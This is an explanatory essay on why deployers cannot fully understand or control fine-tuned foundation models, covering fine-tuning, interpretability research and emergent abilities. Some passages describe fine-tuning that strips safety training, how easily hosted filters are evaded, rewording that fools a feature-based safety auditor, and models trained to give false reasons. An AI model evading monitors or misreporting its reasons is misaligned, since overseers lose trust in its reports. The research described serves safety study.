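# Why opaque models with emergent abilities limit what deployers can understand and control after fine-tuning

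## What does an organisation take on when it builds on a model it did not train?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished, and somebody must adapt it before it can serve a hospital or a law firm.

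Several organisations may be involved in training a model and putting it to use. The provider trains the model and makes it available. A downstream modifier changes it, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A deployer builds or runs an application on a model it did not train. For example, if a software firm fine-tunes Meta's Llama model on clinical letters and sells the resulting tool to a hospital, Meta is the provider. The firm is a modifier and, because it builds the application, also a deployer. The hospital, which runs the tool and treats the patients, is the end deployer.

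Cost is a large part of why organisations build on models they did not train. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. Hospitals and law firms hold confidential data that general models lack, but they rarely have that kind of budget. Providers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt a model to every trade, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Fine-tuning lets organisations adapt a provider's model using their own data, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.

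### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in large matrices. The model turns text into numbers and passes them through the matrices layer by layer. The intermediate results are called internal activations. The output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

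Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The developer's software hides a word within a passage, or the word that comes next, and compares the model's prediction with the real word. It then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This is called self-supervision, because the correct answers come from the text itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. A model can become able to summarise a contract, for example, as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone having set it that task.

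A freshly pretrained model will continue a dangerous passage as readily as a harmless one, so providers add safety training. People or other models rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely, including refusals to help with, say, chemical weapons. This training alters the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, so the provider has no separate safety component to lock before handing the model on.

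Fine-tuning then alters those weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, as Google Cloud's guide to tuning its Gemini models describes it, the customer supplies labelled examples and training shrinks the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. In reinforcement fine-tuning, training uses scores for several attempted answers to each question instead of one example answer. Either way, the modifier specifies what good output looks like on the chosen examples, but not which weights should move or what else may change. Wang and colleagues observe that a modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it, and that the builders need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it.

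Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and many modifiers use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two much narrower matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. The modifier chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and uses a rank of 8. At that width, full fine-tuning of one square matrix would train 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, where the matrices are wider and a modifier can leave many of them unchanged, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable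 parameters and a third of the memory.

The product BA is a full-sized matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, so it can shift all 16.8 million entries of W₀ at once, and the 0.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the model changes. The low rank restricts the pattern of the shifts, but a simple pattern in the weights can still have wide effects on behaviour.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads a dataset, a provider or cloud company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to the resulting model without holding its weights. With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the weights and can inspect, alter and retrain them. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) noted in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that downloading a model avoids any filters on the provider's hosted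 service, though they added that customers may find such filters easy to evade anyway. Williams and colleagues suggest that those who modify a model may be better able to find and fix the risks of their own changes if they hold the weights than if they work through a provider's interface.

Some services fall in between. In February 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* that it would fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen models for customers. Anyone can download the base weights of these models.

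By late 2026 the large American providers offered hosted fine-tuning mostly on older or smaller models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, and of GPT-5 by invitation only. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model in mid-2026, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, although the launch notes for the newer Gemini 4 models that month do not mention tuning.

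A customer of a hosted service therefore depends on the provider's timetable as well as its model. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of it. It will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to train anything new. Its suggested replacement is a GPT-6 model, which customers cannot tune in the same way. A firm that spent months testing its own tuned GPT-4.1 has to start testing again on the new model, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases. An open-weight model has no such shutdown date, but the firm that downloads it must secure and maintain it alone.

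### Who can see, change and test what

| | Provider | Modifier using a hosted service | Modifier holding open weights | End deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Chooses it and can search it | Sees only what the provider publishes | Sees only what the provider publishes | Sees only what the provider publishes |
| Weights | Holds and changes the base model; loses sight of downloaded copies | Changes them through the service without seeing them | Can read, change and test all of them | Usually reaches them only through a finished product |
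| Internal activations | Can record them in any copy it runs | Sees none | Can record them | Sees none, unless it runs an open-weight model itself |
| Fine-tuning data | Can scan uploads to its own service; sees none for downloaded models | Chooses and checks it | Chooses and checks it | Depends on what the vendor discloses |
| Context of use | Sees at most the traffic through its own service | Knows the intended use | Knows the intended use | Knows the users, the stakes and the errors; can test on real cases |

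The organisation that can inspect a model's internals is usually not the one that knows how the model is used. When a hospital runs a discharge tool on a provider's model, the provider can record the model's activations but has never watched a ward clerk use the tool, while the hospital can observe the clerk but not the activations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same split, with providers having the technical expertise and resources and downstream organisations better understanding the setting. An organisation that modifies an open-weight model comes closest to having both the access and the knowledge, but it still lacks the pretraining data.

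Permission to examine a model is also of little use without the resources to do it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which concerns people seeking evidence from AI companies, lists internal documentation, usage logs, computing power and specialised tooling among the things outsiders lack, along with the model and its data. A small deployer is in much the same position with its provider. It may be allowed to test an open-weight model but lack the hardware to do so at scale.

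### Secrecy, lack of expertise and opacity

The blanks in the table have different causes and call for different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning generally: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run.

Secrecy is the easiest problem to document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The drop somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers tightened several indicators that year and added four companies that scored poorly. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models,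 which includes size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 although both release open weights, so a deployer can have all of a model's weights and still know little about the text it was trained on. Companies have defensible reasons for withholding this information, including trade secrets and security. Legal duties of disclosure fill only part of the gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that the documentation the EU's AI Act requires providers to pass on contains only high-level information.

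Lack of expertise is a separate problem that disclosure does not solve. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a critique of language models in emergency settings, argues that the people who sell such software often don't understand how it works, and that developers who can connect to a model's interface may have no training in the technology behind it. Cloud companies have made it easier to work without that training. AWS advertises its reinforcement fine-tuning as requiring no deep machine learning expertise. That description is fair, but it also means that the person who changes the weights may be unable to judge what has changed.

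If the hospital, the software firm and Meta merged into one company with no internal secrets and the best engineers available, secrecy and inexperience would no longer be obstacles. The model would still be opaque in the strict sense, meaning that even people who hold its weights lack a usable explanation of how it turns inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction, warning that even if science closed its gaps in understanding AI, policymakers would still lack the information that developers keep to themselves. In practice these causes occur together, and a deployer who cannot explain an odd answer often can't tell whether the explanation is secret or does not exist.

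### Emergence, homogenization and the argument built on them

Bommasani and colleagues organised their account around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. They used "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In classical machine learning, the rule for a task emerges from examples. In deep learning, the features that the rule uses emerge too, and in foundation models, so do whole functions. Their main example is in-context learning. Users could adapt GPT-3 to a new task by describing it in a prompt, an ability that its developers had neither trained for nor expected, and that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, lacked. They used "homogenization" to mean that many applications are built on the same few models. They worried about the combination because, if nobody knows what a shared model contains, every model adapted from it inherits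 its undiscovered flaws.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepted both themes but complained that the Stanford group had not followed them to their conclusions. He also redefined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from increasing a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. One of his examples is GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size. He expected some new abilities to arrive suddenly, and named hacking and deception among the dangerous ones. He saw homogenization as a source of inertia. An ability could spread in six months to five years, while institutions often take years or decades to respond. His forecast about hacking looks sound, since by November 2026 Google Cloud sold the cybersecurity variants of Gemini 4 only to customers on an approved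 list.

The two definitions support different claims, and researchers still dispute how to define and measure emergence. The Stanford version concerns origins: nobody wrote the behaviour, so nobody has a specification to consult. Steinhardt's concerns growth, and it bears on the deployer whose provider retires one model and offers a larger one in its place. Together with the later spread of fine-tuning, they lead to an argument about deployers that neither text states in full:

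1. An application built on a foundation model takes over that model's abilities and defects, including those nobody has noticed.
2. Nobody, the provider included, can explain how the weights produce behaviour well enough to work out what the model will do in a new situation.
3. Some abilities of large models appear without anyone having foreseen them, so any list of what a model can do may be incomplete.
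4. Fine-tuning can change behaviour beyond the task in the training data, safety behaviour included, in ways that the modifier cannot reliably predict.
5. Tests, interpretability tools and safeguards recover only part of what is missing.
6. Therefore an organisation that deploys a fine-tuned foundation model can understand and control it only in part, and the provider cannot make up the difference.

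A deployer can control a model that nobody can explain if tests cover the conditions of use well enough, so opacity alone does not establish the conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they could do so responsibly because they had long experience of its effects on patients. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which is an empirical claim and a matter of degree.

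The premise about fine-tuning matters for a related reason. A provider tests its model before the deployer fine-tunes it. If fine-tuning changed behaviour only on the chosen task, those tests would still be a reasonable guide to everything else, and the deployer would need to check little beyond its own application. If the side effects are large or erratic, the tests describe a model that the deployer no longer runs. Such side effects also bear on the inheritance premise. Bommasani and colleagues feared that adapted models would keep the flaws of their foundation, but said less about the opposite danger, that an adapted model might lose the safeguards its provider had trained into it.

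## Why can even the developer not explain how a large model works?

The programmer of a payroll system decides each step of the calculation and can point to the line that works out overtime. The code that developers write for a language model sets out how to multiply the matrices and how to adjust the weights after a wrong prediction, but not what method the model will use to predict text. Training searches for weights that predict text well, and any method that works will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

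*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a small example in its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other finds only the last digit, because the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, using a procedure that nobody at Anthropic designed.

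Asking the model would not have revealed its method either. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. In their account, it learned to add because adding improved its predictions, and it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text. They compare training to evolution, in which simple principles also produce intricate mechanisms.

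Anthropic's researchers could read every weight and activation in the model, but they had no way to divide those numbers into meaningful parts.

### Neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, transform the information held at each word. The numbers inside an MLP are its neurons, and they're the obvious place to look for meaning. In image models, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to dogs' heads, but such clear cases seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron responds to both legal French and chess notation, for example, an inspector can learn little from its activity.

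*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. In the paper, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the model represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between the features.

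Their test network squeezes a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors in more important features counting more.

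The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. Let the three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoke wheel, and set b to zero. The overlap between any two directions is cos 120° = −½. Here is what the network restores when one, two or three features are present at strength 1:

| Features present | Before ReLU | Restored |
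|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three occur together, they cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more will coincide in only about 0.7%, so storing a third feature adds very little error. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored more of them.

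The example also shows why inspecting single neurons is misleading. If the two numbers in h are neurons and the first feature points straight up, the vertical neuron responds to all three features and the horizontal neuron responds to the other two. The network has three distinct features, but nobody could find them by inspecting its neurons one at a time.

Whether large language models work this way remains unproven. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. But polysemantic neurons are well documented, so the practical problem exists whatever causes them.

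### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is a set of activations from the language model, φ is a function that leaves most entries of f at zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The list f is far longer than h. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large numbers of active entries, so the autoencoder learns to represent each h with a few of the thousands or millions of entries in f. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one feature. Another language model then reads the passages that activate an entry and writes a label for it, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

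The features an autoencoder finds are often much easier to interpret than neurons, and by mid-2024 the technique worked on models with billions of weights. But a plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the model learned it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites two findings by other researchers. Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, get interpretability scores similar to those for a trained model. Also, two autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data learn different features. So at least some of what an autoencoder finds comes from the autoencoder rather than the model.

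### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers look for circuits, meaning the parts of a model and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out Anthropic's method:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs do instead of rebuilding their input. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
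2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs to form a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word fragment on 50% of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases.
3. Choose one prompt. Add correction terms wherever the replacement goes wrong, and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that the outputs match exactly on that prompt.
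4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them. The result is a graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.
5. Remove the features that matter least. This typically cuts their number tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.
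6. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap the features in question, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The final check is essential, because two networks can give the same output by different means.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step inference.

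In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that such features help determine the final word, because the researchers changed them in a commercial model and got the predicted effect.

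Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases they published are the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one word to another. In its own post on the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company acknowledges that its developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that if an audit with these tools found nothing wrong, that would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe. They had complete access to their own company's model, so no deployer can expect to do better by obtaining the weights.

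### Completeness and scale

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and interpretability research has advanced since then, but Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and poor scaling among the field's unsolved problems in their 2026 survey. Researchers who find a computation that contributes to some behaviour usually cannot tell whether it is the whole cause or one of several. Studies of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, show how hard it is to explain a network completely, even one far smaller than a commercial language model. One team published an explanation of the algorithm these networks use in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete.

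Scale makes the problem harder. According to the survey, training transcoders of Anthropic's kind for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models remain out of reach. Anthropic trained them for Haiku, but that was its lightweight model. Most circuit methods also explain only one word fragment at a time, whereas a hospital's discharge letter contains hundreds. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems fair, because nothing in the evidence shows that a full explanation is impossible.

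Size may not be the main difficulty. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disabled attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, and counted how many had to be disabled before a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. For recalling simple facts, the count was 50 in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of about the same size. For continuing a repeated sequence, it was 22 in Pythia and six in Qwen. Venkatesh attributes Qwen's reliance on fewer heads to a design in which groups of heads share some of their matrices, which most large commercial models use in some form. But the two model families also differ in training data and recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Identifying a critical head also doesn't explain what it does. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, both for recalling facts and for keeping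 track of names, so it may do general work that everything later depends on.

The circuit that researchers find also depends on how they look for it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined methods that score every connection in a model and keep the most important ones. Earlier work had found that the leading method returned a different circuit when given a fresh sample of prompts for the same task. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a better-founded way of scoring connections, but circuits still varied when the prompts were reworded. When a small version of GPT-2 had to match a verb to its subject, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

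The instability under resampling is a measurement problem that better methods can reduce, but the effect of wording seems to come from the model itself, which uses several methods for what a person would call one task. Because a request can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. A provider might trace how its model handles a tidy test question about drug doses and still know little about how it handles a ward clerk's abbreviated version.

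### What formal verification has proved

Ladner and Althoff ask how far researchers can trust the autoencoders and transcoders they use as stand-ins to explain a model. Despite its title, their paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

One experiment compared the 20 most active features for a sentence before and after rewording it. It measured overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. In GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.37, or about 11 shared features out of 20. A full paraphrase reduced it to 0.13, or about five. The newer Gemma 2 2B had a higher overlap of 0.78 after a single synonym replacement. In one example, slightly rewording a request about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked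 the first version and allowed the second.

The formal part concerns the size of the stand-in's errors. For a transcoder TC that imitates an MLP, they try to establish that

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a set H

No number in the transcoder's output is wrong by more than δ for any activation in the set. For an autoencoder, the error is the difference between h and its reconstruction. Verification software proves an upper limit on the worst error, while deliberate attacks establish a lower limit.

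The guarantee holds only for one sentence and one layer of a model with fixed weights. The set H consists of the activations from sampled rewordings of the sentence and all points between them, so a rewording outside the sample might not be covered. Ladner and Althoff could not yet chain the layers together into a guarantee for a whole model, and most of their results are for a version of GPT-2 whose layers are only 768 numbers wide.

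Within those limits, they showed that the errors grow in later layers. The attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth is not just a result of the software's conservative estimates. Retraining the autoencoder with the worst case in mind cut the proven limit on its errors by about 90%, but still only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive rewording. Some of that instability must come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases after one word was replaced with a synonym. Even an accurate stand-in may lack a feature for some dangerous behaviour, and the proof would not reveal the gap.

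For anyone who modifies models, the most important condition is that the weights stay fixed. The formula includes the MLP, so anyone who changes the MLP by fine-tuning has to obtain the proof again.

### Pando: predicting what a fine-tuned model will do

A deployer rarely needs a theory of the whole model. Knowing the rule the model applies to insurance claims, for example, would be enough to predict its decisions on them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with this more modest aim.

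Researchers used LoRA to fine-tune 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to cases described by ten fields, following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those fields. In one scenario the question was whether to buy a car, and the rule might depend on its price and colour. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each answer, a third learned to give a confident but false reason based on irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to give no reason.

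The researchers then gave a more capable language model ten of a fine-tuned model's decisions, in most cases with the output of one interpretability tool as well. It had to infer the rule, and a second model applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases. This design deals with a weakness of earlier tests, in which a tool could look useful when simply asking the model would have worked just as well. Zhong and colleagues state the point formally. If Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D the known decisions, V the model's stated reasons and W the output of the tool, then

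gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not already reveal. A tool that adds nothing new cannot improve the predictions, however impressive its output looks.

The table gives the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly.

| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
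|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked best. When they gave false reasons or none, the only tools that reliably helped were gradient-based ones, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input. Relevance patching was the best of these, adding four or five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. No method scored much above 60% on rules that used four fields, where guessing would score around 50%.

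The gradient tools did somewhat better than their accuracy suggests. They were much better at identifying which fields mattered, but the exact thresholds were hard to recover from ten examples. The output of the other tools depended mostly on which field was being examined, and very little on whether that field affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the method. It ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours and found only small gains.

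The rules were artificial, the model was small, and the auditor could not choose which cases to ask about. Real behaviour is messier, which probably makes the task harder. The autoencoders and the circuit tracer may have been at a disadvantage because both relied on components built for the original Gemma, before this fine-tuning. But a deployer who downloads ready-made tools for a popular model would be in the same position. *Pando* did not test the different technique of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

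### Medicines that nobody could explain

The lack of an explanation would matter little if deployers could do without one, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they can in medical AI. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, as they once prescribed aspirin for pain, without fully knowing how it works. Clinical trials justify its use, and London argues that careful testing can justify using an opaque diagnostic system in the same way. Barez and colleagues, who work on interpretability, similarly question whether anyone would still need it if safety could be guaranteed without it.

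The objection seems right for a model that stays fixed and does a narrow job. If a system has a low error rate on 50,000 X-rays from the hospitals that will use it, explaining its circuits would add little to the case for using it.

Fine-tuning weakens the comparison with drugs. A trial of lithium is informative because pharmacists later dispense the same substance. An organisation that fine-tunes a model and relies on the provider's tests is more like a pharmacy that alters a drug to suit its patients and then cites the manufacturer's trial, which no drug regulator would accept. Experiments show that fine-tuning can have considerable side effects on a model's safety behaviour.

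Still, this reply shows only that somebody has to test the modified model again, not that understanding is necessary. A fine-tuned model can be as stable as a drug if the deployer saves one checkpoint, a fixed copy of the weights, and uses only that. The deployer can then test the copy, usually in far less time than a clinical trial takes.

Understanding how a model works would help people decide what to test. Vane's explanation of aspirin, for instance, covered both its pain relief and its harm to the stomach, because both come from blocking the same family of chemicals in the body. A chemist developing a similar drug therefore knew to check for stomach damage. Neither the provider of a language model nor a firm that modifies it has an explanation that covers as much. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. So a software firm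 that fine-tunes a model on clinical letters has no principled way to decide which of the provider's tests it can safely skip. The cautious course is to repeat every test that matters for patients, including tests of behaviour unrelated to the letters.

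## Can a model's new abilities be foreseen?

A modifier who is willing to repeat every relevant test still has to know which abilities to test for. The provider has the same problem when it decides which dangers to look for before release. Both could plan their tests better if they could predict what a larger or further-trained model will be able to do. Researchers can predict a model's training loss accurately, but they have had much less success predicting its abilities.

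### Scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a simple curve as models grow:

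L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here N is the number of weights, N_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data, and α is about 0.076, provided the model has enough text to learn from. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, whatever its original size. Providers use such curves to plan expensive training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

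But the loss is an average over everything in the text, from punctuation to chemistry. A 16% reduction could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from a large improvement on a few difficult passages, so a forecast of the loss isn't enough to predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. (Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model behave badly elsewhere, is a different phenomenon with a similar name.)

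Most of their examples involved few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model's weights stay the same. For these cases they used a more specific definition, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), in which the model performs at random until it reaches a certain scale and then performs well above random. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold for one family of models is a poor guide to the threshold for another.

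By definition, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and that can't be forecast. The second condition follows from the first only if the forecaster considers nothing but the small models' near-zero scores.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, exact-match scores rise sharply while the loss and the probability of each correct token change smoothly.

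Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p³⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The second column falls steadily as the model improves. The third stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

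A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, the model answers about one question in 800 perfectly, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher would then record a rare ability as absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had called emergent on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under one of two scores. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise.

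This is strong evidence that a sudden jump in a model's score does not show that its abilities changed suddenly. It also means forecasters can usefully track partial credit in small models instead of waiting for whole answers to be correct.

### Why deployers still face surprises

A hospital can't use a prescription with even one wrong digit, and a model that gets 95% of tokens right will make an error in about four out of five 30-token prescriptions. The rise from 4% to 74% turns a tool that nobody could use into one that might be worth checking by hand. The same applies to misuse, since an attack on a computer system usually works or fails as a whole. Gradual change inside the model can therefore still produce a fairly abrupt change in what people can do with it.

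All-or-nothing tasks also magnify errors in a forecast. If a provider predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 for its next model and is off by up to one percentage point either way, the share of correct 30-token answers could be anywhere from 16% to 29%. Longer outputs are more sensitive: over 300 tokens, an accuracy of 0.99 gives 5% perfect answers, and 0.999 gives 74%. The formula ignores that many different wordings of a letter are acceptable, which makes real text more forgiving, and that one early mistake often leads to more, which makes it less forgiving.

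Partial credit only helps with abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Nobody could have plotted the growth of in-context learning before GPT-3, because nobody was looking for it. Lists of known dangers partly help testers decide what to look for. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalogue that testers can use as a checklist, but they warn that it is not exhaustive.

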